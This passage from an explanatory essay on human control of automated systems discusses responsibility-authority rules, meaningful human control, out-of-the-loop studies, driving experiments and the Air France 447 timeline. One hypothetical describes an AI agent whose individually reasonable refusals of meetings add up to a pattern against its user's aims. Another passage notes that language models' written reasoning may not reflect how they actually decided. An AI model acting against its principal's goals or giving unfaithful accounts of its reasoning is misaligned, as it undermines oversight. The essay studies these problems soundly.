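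For each situation she can't rule out, there is an action that stops the machine, but no single action works in all of them. If w is a situation she can't rule out, a is an action and S(a, w) means "a stops the machine in w", then ∀w ∃a S(a, w) is true and ∃a ∀w S(a, w) is false. Ability in the useful sense requires the second statement to be true.

A label on the stop button would give her this ability by removing one of the columns. She would also have it if the wrong button did nothing and she had time to press both. The plan "press left, then right" works in either column, so she doesn't need to know beforehand which button stops the machine, but she does have to remember that she has already pressed the left one. If each press takes two seconds and the machine will injure someone in three seconds, she can't rely on the plan.

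An investigator who writes that "the operator only had to press the left button" is making the true statement but may be confusing it with the false one. This mistake is easy to make in hindsight because the investigator knows which column the worker was in.

The strict standard is too demanding for everyday use because it requires certain success. No driver can be certain of stopping on ice, but most people would call a careful driver able to handle a winter road. Chin and colleagues' looser standard, which requires reliable success, suits such cases better. Someone who operates a dangerous machine by guessing, with a one-in-two chance of being right, lacks ability by either standard.

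### When nobody can give the operator control

The work psychologist Gudela Grote and her colleagues conclude that people should answer only for what they can control. This goes further than asking designers to help operators. If designers can't give an operator control over part of a system, the company shouldn't make her responsible for supervising that part, because she can't fulfill that duty.

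Someone must still be responsible. A company that put a driver in charge of software too fast for her to correct chose the software, the training and whether to sell the car, and it should answer for those choices. In practice, designers would have to state, before a system goes into use, which failures the operator can deal with and who answers for the rest. This would make it harder to write "the operator will monitor the system" in a specification and treat the problem as solved. Bainbridge's advice not to build the plant still applies where neither a person nor an automatic response can prevent an unacceptable accident.

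The designers controlled how much testing they did, and whether they released a system that left somebody else to deal with whatever they had missed. They might object that they couldn't control an unforeseen fault either, but that may excuse them only from blame for the fault itself.

### Measuring the shares

No instrument measures responsibility, authority and ability on a common scale. Courts sometimes divide liability between an operator, her employer and a manufacturer by percentages, but only after harm has occurred. Flemisch and his co-authors accept that responsibility is usually divided beforehand in words rather than numbers. For example, the manufacturer is responsible for a correctly working product, and the user for using it as the manual instructs.

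Even accurate percentages could mislead. Suppose a shop manager is allowed to set the opening hours but not the prices, and answers to head office for sales lost through high prices but not for the hours. If each is half of her job, her responsibility and authority are both 50 per cent, and the rule appears to hold. But she is in a double bind, because she answers for prices she isn't allowed to set. It is better to apply the rule task by task. She should have the authority to change everything she answers for, and the ability to change everything she has authority over.

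The company that wants to sell or use the system usually has to judge what people are able to do. A carmaker might find that rested volunteers in a simulator take over safely within five seconds, and then allow the same five seconds to a driver who has been at the wheel for many hours. The company has the best data but also a reason to be optimistic, so an outside body should check the estimate under realistic conditions.

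The rule also sets only upper limits. An operator with no authority and no responsibility satisfies it, and so does a company where everyone is in that position and nobody is in control of anything. Designers therefore also need to check that every task has someone to cover it, and methods for assigning roles can help with this.

### People who chose not to learn or to ask

The rule can be too generous if applied only to a driver's ability at the moment of an accident. A driver who never read the manual may be unable to respond to a warning light, but lowering her responsibility to match her ability would reward ignorance.

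The rule also applies to the time before the light came on. Last month she had the manual, an hour to spare and permission to read it, so she could have learned what the light meant. She can be held responsible for not learning it, even if she could no longer have prevented the crash once the light came on. This reasoning doesn't apply to the Boeing 737 MAX pilots who had never learned that the software existed, because they had no manual that explained it.

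It also applies to authority. Imagine a site manager who suspects that head office would let her shut down a dangerous conveyor belt if she asked, but who doesn't ask because she prefers not to be the one who decides. She lacks the authority to stop the belt, but she is allowed to ask for it and should answer for not doing so. How much a person should answer for not asking depends on what asking involves. Hirschhorn's workers had an official way to request changes, but using it for every faulty step would have brought much of their work to a halt. Their managers had made authority slow to obtain, and bear most of the responsibility for the workers not having it.

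## Control as responsiveness to human reasons

Flemisch's rule compares a person's responsibility with her authority and ability. It doesn't cover whether a machine that nobody is steering still behaves as people have reason to want. Philosophers of meaningful human control start from that question.

The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. The campaign group Article 36 introduced it in a 2013 report on British weapons, according to *Human-controllable AI*, a review of the field by Liu and Xu (2025). Many diplomats and campaigners soon agreed that weapons should stay under such control, but they had no detailed theory of what that meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) bases its theory on an account of when people are responsible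 for their own actions.

### Guidance control

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published that earlier theory in 1998. They are compatibilists, who think people can be responsible for their actions even if genes, upbringing and circumstances fully explain those actions. This makes the theory easier to apply to machines, because if responsibility required a special human power to act independently of causes, handing any decision to a machine might remove responsibility for it.

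For Fischer and Ravizza, a person is responsible for an action if she has guidance control over it. To have it, she must act from a mechanism that is her own and responds to reasons. A mechanism is whatever process leads her to act, such as weighing her options.

The mechanism has to recognise strong reasons and act on them in a broad enough range of circumstances, though not in all. A thief can meet this condition if the process that led him to steal would have led him to stop if he had seen a strong enough reason. A man with severe agoraphobia may not meet it, because when he sees someone collapse in the street and knows he ought to help, he can't make himself go outside.

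To own a decision-making mechanism, a person must believe, on evidence, that her decisions affect the world and that other people may react to her morally because of them. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin owns that way of deciding, so she can't blame the coin. A brainwashed person may respond very well to reasons, but those reasons are somebody else's.

A person can have guidance control over an outcome they could not have avoided. Suppose a woman sells her car because she needs the money, unaware that her brother would have tricked her into selling it if she had hesitated. She would have sold it either way, but she has guidance control over the sale because she sold it for her own reasons and through her own thinking. Porter and colleagues' control condition is stricter because it requires that a person could in practice have chosen not to cause the outcome.

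### Tracking and tracing

Fischer and Ravizza focused mainly on processes inside one person's mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that an automated system can be part of the mechanism through which people act. The mechanism then includes the machine, the people who operate it and the displays they use, and can extend to the surrounding roads and laws.

Their tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software and equipment separate people from the result. They take the word "tracking" from Robert Nozick, who held that a person knows something only if her belief tracks the facts, meaning that she would believe it if it were true and wouldn't if it were false. A belief about the time that is right only because a stopped clock happened to show the correct hour doesn't meet this condition.

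Good results are therefore not enough for meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell photos of wolves from photos of huskies by detecting snow in the background. It answered correctly until somebody showed it a photo of a husky in the snow. A system under meaningful human control has to respond both to the relevant facts, such as whether a child is in the road, and to the reasons those facts give people.

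Ownership becomes the tracing condition, which requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, its capabilities and possible effects. She must also understand that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards her because of those effects.

Philosophers already used the idea of tracing to explain why a drunk driver is responsible for a crash even though he can't control the car properly at the time. His responsibility traces back to his choice to drink when he knew he would be driving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to several people. A pilot, for example, should check beforehand that a collision-avoidance system will let him do what he ought to do. He must rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics for much of this check, so if the system fails through no fault of his own, the responsibility may trace back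 to one of them. Designers also have a duty not to make such checks unreasonably difficult.

Tracing mostly concerns awareness of the system and of one's own responsibility. Tracking has part of the role that power has in other accounts, but it is a different relation. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* describes it as the degree to which a system's behaviour varies with its controllers' reasons, rather than mainly as a causal link between them. A road-safety official can have some control of this kind over a car she has never touched, if the car follows the rules she wrote.

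### Why a switch is neither enough nor always necessary

Suppose an electricity company uses software to choose which customers to disconnect for unpaid bills, and a clerk has to press a button to confirm each choice. She has a few seconds per case and sees only an account number. If a customer depended on a breathing machine at home, the clerk would still press the button, so the system fails to track a very strong reason. She also doesn't know how the software chooses, and she thinks of the decisions as the computer's, so she doesn't meet the tracing condition. Unless a colleague meets it, the company fails both conditions, even though a person confirms every disconnection.

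*Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* argues that putting an operator in the chain is too loose a requirement, because operators often lack the information and time they need, and the way a system presents information can bias them. The clerk's button would give her more control if she could see the customer's medical needs and had ten minutes to telephone.

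Some critics of autonomous weapons, including Peter Asaro, hold that a human must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't think control always has to be exercised so close to the action. If a driverless shuttle can't deal safely with pedestrians and cyclists, planners can give it a separate lane. It then never meets them, so the whole arrangement still tracks the reason not to injure anyone. If the manager who runs the shuttle understands its limits and knows that people will rightly blame her for sending it elsewhere, the tracing condition is also met, even though nobody is on board.

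But following official rules may not be enough for control. Roorda argued that commanders could keep sufficient control of autonomous weapons by following NATO's targeting procedures. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that a commander might follow the procedures without being able to judge how accurate a weapon is, or whether an enemy could take over its software. Programmers may know the weapon's limits well but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody then understands both the weapon's limits and their own responsibility for its use, so tracing fails even though everyone meant well.

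A system can also meet both conditions and still do terrible things. Suppose a commander knows that a weapon can't comply with the laws of war and uses it in an unlawful attack to gain an advantage. On this account, the weapon is under meaningful human control because it serves her reasons, and she is to blame for what it does.

### The two conditions in a partially automated car

A car that can complete most trips by itself may still require its driver to watch the road and take over when an alarm sounds. To meet the tracking condition, such a car must obey traffic law and sometimes follow unwritten conventions that serve other road users, such as letting another car merge. It does not have to act on its driver's personal view that stop signs are optional. Because the driver is part of the system, the system can still meet the condition when the software misses something, if the driver notices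 and brakes.

Tracing is more likely to fail. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) describes a carmaker that knows the limits of its software and of its drivers, but uses its terms and conditions to shift responsibility to the drivers. The driver accepts that she is responsible but badly overestimates the car, or her own ability to take over. Neither meets the tracing condition, which requires both the technical understanding that the carmaker has and the sense of responsibility that the driver has.

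| Situation | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| The software misses a lane closure, but a driver who knows its limits is watching and brakes | Holds, because car and driver respond together | Holds |
| The software misses the closure, and the driver trusts it to stop | Fails | Fails, unless someone at the maker understands the limit and accepts responsibility |
| The software handles every road well, but the driver doesn't understand it and the maker disclaims responsibility | Holds | Fails |

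Nobody gets hurt in the last row's case, so the failure is easy to overlook. The failure matters when a software update or a new kind of junction makes the car less reliable, because nobody who understands the problem believes they are responsible for fixing it.

A warning doesn't necessarily make a driver fit to take over. Calvert, Johnsen and George (2023), in *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control*, cite research in which drivers took between 2 and 26 seconds to take over. At 108 km/h a car travels 60 metres in 2 seconds and 780 metres in 26. If a carmaker relies on drivers to respond within 100 metres, many of them won't be able to, even if they agreed to do so. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want designers to find out what drivers are able and motivated to do in practice, and to change training and licensing where necessary.

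### Near and far reasons

A driver usually has several reasons for a single movement of the wheel. She may steer right to leave the motorway, to get home, to go to bed early and, ultimately, to do well at work the next day. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio arrange such reasons on a scale from near ("proximal") to far ("distal"). Proximal reasons tend to be simpler and closer in time to the action, while distal reasons include general plans and values.

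They contrast this with the traffic psychologist John Michon's 1985 model, which divides driving into planning a trip, choosing manoeuvres and operating the car. On one reading, a passenger controls a car that merely follows her general plan, even if she has no idea how it drives. The model also applies equally to a human and a computer, so it doesn't help identify who is responsible.

The scale includes other people's reasons as well as the driver's. A traffic light reflects the intentions of the people who designed the junction, and a car that stops at it responds to those intentions. Automation and human control can therefore increase together. A car that keeps to the speed limit when its driver wants to go faster responds less to her and more to the society that set the limit.

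Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest that when reasons conflict, the car should respond to the nearest reason that doesn't conflict with a farther one. In their example, Lucy wants to drive home manually, and the car lets her. When she fails to slow down for an obstruction, the car takes over again, because her near reason to steer now conflicts with a farther reason, her safety.

This gives the right answer for Lucy, but only because safety happens to be the far reason. Suppose she sees a dog in the road and wants to brake, while her far reason is to reach an interview that could change her career. Under the rule, the car would keep going unless someone had made the dog's safety an even farther reason. A reason's distance from an action doesn't determine its importance, so designers have to decide the importance separately.

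### Four properties for engineers

An engineer can't build "responsiveness to relevant reasons" directly, so in *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose four more specific properties. One of their examples is a program that scores job applicants on their facial expressions, words and tone of voice in recorded interviews. It was trained on interviews with current employees and on their performance reviews. The employer sets a pass mark but gets no explanation of the scores.

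| Property | What it requires | In the hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| A moral operating domain | People specify where the system can work and where it ought to, and keep it there | The employer decides, after hearing from applicants, whether to judge anyone by facial expressions at all |
| Compatible pictures of the task | People and machines represent the task, and each other's limits, in ways that fit together | "Teamwork" means the same to the employer, the applicants and the software |
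| Ability and authority to match responsibility | Flemisch's rule | The manager who approves the list has time and information to assess applicants herself |
| Links between machine actions and human decisions | People know they are responsible when they decide, and others can find those decisions later | Records show who set the pass mark, and she knew she would answer for its effects |

The first property extends carmakers' practice of specifying the roads and weather in which their software is supposed to work. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add moral limits, because a system may be able to do something it shouldn't, just as a hammer works well as a weapon.

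The proponents of the fourth property acknowledge that it is stricter than the original tracing condition. A rejected applicant gains little from knowing that somebody at the company understands the software, but if she can find out who set the pass mark, she can ask that person for their reasons.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues developed the list through discussions among engineers, designers and philosophers, and they illustrate it with imagined cases. They didn't test whether systems with these properties cause less harm or leave fewer disputes about responsibility. They also concede that moral limits are the hardest to enforce and will stay blurred because people disagree about them, so they want people, rather than software, to decide when a system should depart from its limits.

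### Whose reasons count

A passenger may want to get home before a football match starts, while the people who live along the route want her car to go slowly. The tracking condition requires only that the reasons a system responds to be human and relevant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that whose reasons are relevant is a matter of moral and political judgement. They accept that people who share their theory may disagree about whether a particular system satisfies it.

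Choosing the right people doesn't always settle what a system should do. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, points out that good reasons often fail to favour one option. The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the example of choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Perhaps neither career is better, but they aren't equally good either. If they were, a slightly higher salary for lawyers would settle the choice, and it often doesn't. An officer deciding how to treat soldiers who have mutinied over unpaid wages also has several defensible options. A program could calculate an answer by scoring every consideration on one scale, but its designers would have to invent that scale.

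Kozlovski suspects that the scale of near and far reasons requires such a unit. That may be unfair, since ordering reasons by distance doesn't require a common measure of their worth. But the officer needs to weigh the reasons, and a scale without that measure can't be used to do so.

A public decision can sometimes settle how to weigh competing reasons. No calculation can show that a motorway's speed limit should be 110 rather than 120 km/h, because there is no agreed way to weigh drivers' time against people's safety. Once a government has chosen 110, though, a car has a definite limit to track. A hospital could similarly adopt a rule for choosing between two patients who need the same organ. Kozlovski adds that a doctor who follows a program's recommendation in such a case would need to know which trade-offs its designers built in before she could justify the choice to the patient who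 didn't get the organ. The program could also flag these cases and leave them to her, although it would be of little use if such cases were common.

### Good reasons and the reasons people have

A driver heads for a bridge because she believes it is open, but it closed an hour ago. Her belief is a motivating reason, one she acts on. The closure is a normative reason, a fact that counts against driving there. Veluwenkamp (2022) argues that systems should track normative reasons, because theories like Fischer and Ravizza's are about responding to good reasons. A manipulated person still acts on her beliefs and desires, but she lacks control because she doesn't respond to the good reasons against what she is doing.

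Kozlovski's counterexample is a gambling addict who tells his car to drive him to a casino, where he plans to gamble away his child's college fund. He has excellent reasons not to go, but it seems wrong for the car to refuse. A moral operating domain could handle this case by making the car responsible for how it drives and leaving the choice of destination to its passengers. Veluwenkamp could also reply that a person's right to decide where he goes is itself a good reason for the car to obey.

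A commander who orders an unlawful attack is a harder case for Veluwenkamp. The commander's weapon responds to bad reasons, so if tracking requires good ones, the weapon seems to be outside meaningful human control, although she is clearly responsible. The best solution is to count the commander as part of the system. Like Fischer and Ravizza's thief, she could recognise the reasons against the attack and act on them, so she and the weapon together are responsive to good reasons even though she ignored them this time.

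Veluwenkamp also objects that, on some moral theories, everyone has the same reason to bring about the best outcome. A car that avoids a child then responds to a reason that its driver, its maker and a passer-by all share, so its behaviour doesn't show which of them is in control. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, reply that many reasons belong to people through their roles. For example, a professor has a reason to make time for her students that a stranger doesn't have. They accept that this limits their answer to systems that act for someone in a definite role. Advocates of the theory could instead rely on tracing alone to identify the responsible person, but then tracking would have a smaller role than they have claimed.

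### How to measure tracking

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio treat tracking and tracing as criteria that a system can meet to different degrees. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also expect people to set a threshold for how reliable a system's responses must be. Someone therefore has to measure how fully a system meets the criteria and how reliably it responds.

Nozick's idea suggests testing a system by changing one reason, keeping everything else the same and seeing whether its behaviour changes. Suppose testers simulate 100 trips on which a pedestrian is about to cross and 100 on which nobody is there. One car slows down on 95 of the first group and 5 of the second, so its score is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. Another car drives slowly throughout every trip. It may never hit anyone, but its score is 1 − 1 = 0 because it drives just as slowly when nobody is there.

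The test can mislead in the same way as the wolf photos. If every simulated pedestrian wears a bright jacket, a high score may only show that the car responds to bright jackets. Testers have to vary the clothing, the light and anything else the software might have learned to rely on by accident, but they can't test every possibility.

Combining scores is also difficult. A car that scores 0.9 for pedestrians and 0.4 for letting others merge averages 0.65, as does a car with those scores reversed, though the second car should not be on the road. Testers need weights to tell the two apart, and choosing weights means judging how much each reason matters. Testers can still show clearly that a car fails to respond to a particular reason. Researchers have also begun to study both conditions in drivers.

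### Whether one informed person is enough

Imagine a junior test engineer at a large carmaker discovers that its software doesn't recognise parked fire engines. She knows that people would rightly blame her for keeping quiet, so she reports the problem, but her managers don't read the report. The tracing condition, taken literally, is met, because one person understands both the system and her own responsibility. But she can't change the software, and the people who can don't know about it.

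The condition as stated requires awareness but not power. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven seem to intend more, since they write that tracing requires people who are "capable and motivated" to prevent unwanted outcomes. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues explicitly require the people responsible to have ability and authority, and everyone who makes a morally important decision about the system to understand its moral effects. The carmaker would meet neither requirement. These stricter requirements are an improvement because, without them, a company could meet the tracing condition by employing one well-informed person and ignoring her.

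It is also unclear how much the informed person has to understand. Kozlovski discusses Herbert, a hiring manager who rejects an applicant because an accredited program recommended it. He reasonably believes the program is fair, but it is biased against Black women. He can explain why he trusted the program but not why it recommended rejecting her.

Software that explains its recommendations could help him, but a program may combine thousands of small factors, which makes any short explanation misleading. Kozlovski also cites research showing that the reasoning a language model writes out doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer. Santoni de Sio has since written that explainable software is neither necessary nor sufficient to close responsibility gaps. That seems right for Herbert's company. A director who had compared the results for different groups of applicants would have found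 the bias without an explanation of any single score, and could have stopped using the program.

### Setting out the reasons in advance

The distinction between near and far reasons has become more useful with AI agents, programs that plan and carry out many steps by themselves. Baum and colleagues imagine an agent that handles dozens of items of correspondence an hour for a professor who leads a research group. If she approved each one, she would save no time, and if she only reviewed general patterns now and then, she would miss much of what she cares about.

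Over a week the agent declines many meetings, each for a good near reason, such as a full diary. Most of the people it turns away are students, because they tend to ask at short notice. This pattern conflicts with one of the professor's far reasons, her commitment to mentoring, but she couldn't see the pattern from any single refusal.

Baum and colleagues propose that the professor write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts work. It sets out what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, which values it should consider when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must hand a decision back to her. She then inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda. For example, she might add that it should ask her before declining a student. They draw on the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who divided a supervisor's work into planning, teaching the machine, monitoring, intervening and learning.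 Their proposal moves much of the effort from monitoring to the stages before and after, so the professor has to do less of the watching that Bainbridge thought people couldn't do.

The professor still has to notice the pattern when she inspects the records, and she could miss it as easily as an operator misses a slow drift on a gauge. Baum and colleagues recognise that the agenda has no effect unless the software responds to it. They defend the proposal with philosophical argument and don't report a trial. They also think she must answer for the agent's conduct even when she is not at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions.

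Liu and Xu conclude that meaningful human control still has no universally accepted definition and is not part of international humanitarian law. They call it more a philosophy of control than a specific theory that people can act on. Their own version differs from the one developed at Delft. For high-risk work such as surgery, they want AI only to support humans, who make the final decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would allow a system to act without a human operating it if it met both conditions. A hospital that buys a surgical robot "under meaningful human control" would therefore need to ask whether the robot can act without a surgeon's decision.

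## Whether a supervisor can stay aware enough to be in control

Giving a surgeon the final decision protects the patient only if the surgeon understands what the robot is doing at the time. The same is true of a driver who has to brake when her car misses a lane closure, and of a pilot who has to take over from an autopilot. Flemisch's rule and the tracking condition both allow a system to rely on a person who lets a machine do the work and steps in when it fails.

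Critics object that watching a machine destroys the awareness a person needs in order to step in. Bainbridge argued this in 1983, and researchers have since tested parts of her argument on people supervising navigation software, autopilots and cars.

### The out-of-the-loop problem

People who supervise automation are often poor at taking over when it fails, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop performance problem. A 2000 presentation by SA Technologies, the engineer Mica Endsley's firm, attributes it to lost skill and lost situation awareness, or knowing what is going on. Bainbridge had already described lapses of attention, and the presentation adds too much trust in the machine and changes in feedback, as when a driver no longer feels a crosswind through the wheel. A supervisor may also take in information passively because she doesn't have to use it to make decisions.

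She also has to keep track of what the automation is doing. The presentation gives the example of an Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992. The crew may have told the autopilot to descend at 3,300 feet per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees.

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had participants do a navigation task with the help of an expert system, which then failed. Participants with lower situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. How much awareness they lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept while the system was working. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause of the loss was the change from active to passive processing.

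Even an attentive supervisor may lose awareness when the system makes the decisions. Similarly, a passenger who is driven to a friend's house sees every turn but often can't find the way alone a week later, while the driver, who had to choose each turn, can. An alarm may get a bored supervisor's attention, but it can't give her the understanding she would have gained by making the decisions herself.

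The experiment supports the distinction between observability and a good process model, since people can have the information and still not understand the situation. It also supports Flemisch's rule, because a supervisor's ability can fall while her authority stays the same. However, the problem Endsley and Kiris found was slower decisions, which matter more when a car is skidding than when someone is planning a route.

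### How automation changes the feeling of control

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, studied whether people supervising an autopilot still feel that they cause what the aircraft does. Psychologists call this feeling the sense of agency. Thirteen people from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, none of them expert at controlling aircraft, watched a simulated flight and avoided other traffic. The computer always detected the conflict, but it did more of the remaining work at each level of automation:

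| Level | Chooses the new heading | Dials it in | Presses the button to engage it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person | Person | Person |
| 2 | Computer | Person | Person |
| 3 | Computer | Computer | Person |
| 4 | Computer | Computer | Computer |

After nine trials at each level, participants rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre. As an indirect measure of this feeling, they also estimated the time between the engagement of the command and a message showing whether it had worked. The true delay was 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds. People tend to judge the time between a voluntary action and its result as shorter than the same interval after an involuntary movement, an effect called intentional binding.

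Ratings fell with each increase in automation, and the estimated intervals grew longer. Within each person, the two measures had a strong negative correlation, averaging −0.84. At the shortest delay, however, automation made no significant difference to the estimates.

The first three levels are the most informative because participants pressed the same button in all of them. They felt less responsible for causing the manoeuvre if the computer had already chosen the heading, and less again if it had also dialled it in. The fourth level is harder to compare because participants timed the interval from a light and a sound instead of their own keypress. The experiment is psychological evidence for the complaint about the clerk who confirms disconnections, since people who press only the last button in a process keep little of the feeling of having caused the result.

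Nobody in the experiment had to take over from a failed autopilot, and Berberian and colleagues left open whether people who feel more in control also perform better. Some researchers think they do. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (2021) mentions a proposal that losing the sense of agency is one cause of the out-of-the-loop problem.

Reviews since 2012 have broadened the finding but haven't settled that question. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* (2019) interprets the longer intervals as a sign that automation makes people perceive a weaker causal link between an action and its effect. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (2022) describes an experiment in which participants felt most agency when they had many options and least when they had only one. In another experiment, people felt less agency when they ordered somebody else to act than when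 they acted themselves. Supervisors often have few options and mostly give orders, so their sense of agency may be weak even when the automation is simple.

### A driving experiment with silent failures

To find out whether people who feel in control perform better, researchers have to measure both the feeling and the behaviour. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* measured both in 24 drivers aged 23 to 36, recruited from students and researchers at Delft. Each wore a virtual-reality headset and drove repeatedly along a rural road at a fixed 50 km/h, overtaking slower traffic while other vehicles came towards them. They could steer but had no pedals.

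Each driver did one trial by hand, four with haptic shared control and four with traded control. In shared control, the driver and the automation applied force to the wheel at the same time. In traded control, the automation gave up steering when the driver pushed the wheel hard enough and gradually resumed after she stopped pushing. In every automated trial, the automation steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to prevent the collision.

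Drivers reacted sooner under shared control than under traded control, by 1.33 standard deviations, a large difference. Their peak force was also lower and their time to collision longer, although the difference in time to collision was only 0.35 standard deviations. Time to collision is the more reliable comparison, because the researchers identified reactions differently in the two modes. They timed a reaction from when the driver's force opposed the automation's under shared control, and from when the driver took over the steering under traded control.

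Drivers also tended to give shared control higher ratings for how much control they felt they had. But once the researchers allowed for the mode, slower reactions went with higher ratings, the opposite of what they had predicted. These two findings are compatible, as some invented numbers show:

| Trial | Reaction time | Rating of control |
|---|---|---|
| Shared control, early reaction | 0.6 seconds | 7 |
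| Shared control, late reaction | 0.8 seconds | 8 |
| Traded control, early reaction | 1.4 seconds | 5 |
| Traded control, late reaction | 1.6 seconds | 6 |

Overall, drivers react faster and rate their sense of control higher under shared control, but within each mode, slower reactions go with higher ratings. Drivers who felt in control may have become complacent and reacted late, or reacting late may have felt more like taking charge because it required a bigger correction.

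The evidence for the surprising result is rather weak. The researchers tested 15 predicted links between ratings and behaviour, and only one went as predicted. With 15 tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold, chance alone would produce 0.75 significant results on average. The link between slow reactions and high ratings had a p-value of 0.014, which wouldn't survive a standard correction for that many tests (0.05 ÷ 15, or about 0.003).

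The link that matched the prediction would still hold after the correction. The more a driver and the automation pushed against each other, the less she felt the car understood her intentions. But the car was following a recorded path with fixed settings, so it did not understand any driver's intentions.

Participants knew that the automation might steer them into a collision, and it steered towards one in every automated trial. These trials each lasted less than two minutes. The experiment is therefore good evidence about how people intervene when they are alert, and its results favour shared control for that purpose. It can't show whether people would still be alert after an uneventful hour, which was Bainbridge's main worry.

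### Feeling in control and being in control

None of the five accounts treats feeling in control as enough to be in control. A child in the back seat with a toy steering wheel may feel in control of the car, while a nervous learner who is driving well may feel that she barely is.

Feeling in control and being in control often go together. In Berberian's experiment, people felt less in control as they did less, so their feelings were roughly accurate. In the driving experiment, drivers' feeling of being understood had no basis in how the car worked, and they may have felt most in control when they reacted late. A carmaker that tested its system only by asking drivers how they felt could improve its scores just by making the steering wheel lighter.

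The feeling of being in control still matters for responsibility. A driver who thinks of steering as the car's job may not act when she needs to, even if she can. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*, a 2014 review, recommends that designers balance computer assistance against the sense of agency, particularly where a supervisor is responsible for failures. A carmaker should therefore measure drivers' sense of agency as well as reaction times and near misses, and investigate when the results conflict.

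### What Tesla drivers reported

In *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025) studied people who supervise automation every day. They analysed 99 of 103 interviews with drivers who had Tesla's Autopilot or Full Self-Driving Beta, leaving out four in German. The interviews lasted 78 minutes on average.

The researchers searched the transcripts for passages about four safety features. They compared each driver's description of a feature with Tesla's own, and noted whether the driver felt safe and trusted it. Drivers' descriptions matched Tesla's, and drivers felt safe and trusted the feature, in more than 80 per cent of mentions of blind-spot monitoring and of the feature that keeps a car from drifting out of its lane. Both results were less common for emergency braking and collision warnings.

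The systems did not behave as drivers expected when the technology reached its limits, the weather was bad or the road infrastructure was poor. In other cases a feature worked as Tesla described, but the driver was unhappy with it. Drivers also differed in how consistently they kept their hands on the wheel and stayed alert, how confident they were, and which of the two systems they used.

No driver described a feature as failing and still viewed it positively, which suggests that drivers adjust their trust when they notice a failure. But they could not report failures they had missed. If a blind-spot monitor misses a van and nobody changes lanes, the driver has no failure to report. Out-of-the-loop drivers are particularly likely to overlook failures like this, so interviews are least informative about the drivers who supervise worst.

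The percentages also count mentions in conversation, so they are not failure rates. Someone whose car has braked correctly a hundred times may talk only about the one time it didn't. The researchers asked drivers whether they were typically "fully attentive and alert at all times", which is hard to answer for anyone whose attention drifts. They recruited participants through Tesla groups on social media and referrals. Tesla had chosen the Beta users partly by their safety scores, so these drivers were probably keener and more careful than most.

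Suryana and colleagues also assumed that the driver is responsible for the car, because Tesla's instructions assign her that role. Their findings can show whether drivers accept this duty and try to fulfil it, but not whether it is reasonable to give it to them.

Tesla's software has changed since these interviews. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a study of 17 people who had used Full Self-Driving for at least six months, notes that the Beta was widely seen as more error-prone than the supervised version that followed. Some of the mismatches drivers described may therefore have disappeared. However, Suryana and colleagues cite earlier work in which long experience of reliable automation often led Tesla drivers to watch the road like passengers, and some fell asleep. Better software may therefore make fewer mistakes but leave drivers less able to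 catch those that remain.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Searchers recovered its flight recorders from the seabed almost two years later, and France's accident investigators, the BEA, published their final report in July 2012.

The captain had gone to rest at about 2:00, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. They were paying attention. At 2:06 the pilot flying, in the right-hand seat, warned the cabin crew to expect turbulence. Two minutes later the copilots turned slightly left, slowed down and switched on the engine de-icing. Ice crystals then blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected.

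The aircraft soon stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. Pilots normally recover from a stall by lowering the nose.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects, then the automatic thrust. The pilot flying takes the controls and raises the nose. The stall warning sounds twice, briefly. |
| 2:10:16 | His colleague says that they have lost the speeds. He then points out that they are climbing and tells the pilot flying several times to descend. |
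| 2:10:36 | The left-hand speed display becomes valid again after 29 seconds. The aircraft is at about 37,000 feet and still climbing. |
| 2:10:51 | The stall warning sounds continuously. The pilot flying increases thrust and raises the nose. |
| About 2:11:06 | All three speed displays agree. The pilot flying keeps raising the nose, and the aircraft reaches its highest point, about 38,000 feet. |
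| 2:11:37 | His colleague takes over the controls, and the pilot flying takes them back almost at once without announcing it. |
| About 2:11:42 | The captain returns. Within seconds the speeds become invalid and the stall warning stops. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. |
| About 2:12:17 | The pilot flying lowers the nose. The speeds become valid, and the stall warning starts again. |
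| About 2:13:47 | Both copilots move their control sticks at the same time. |
| 2:14:28 | The recordings end. |

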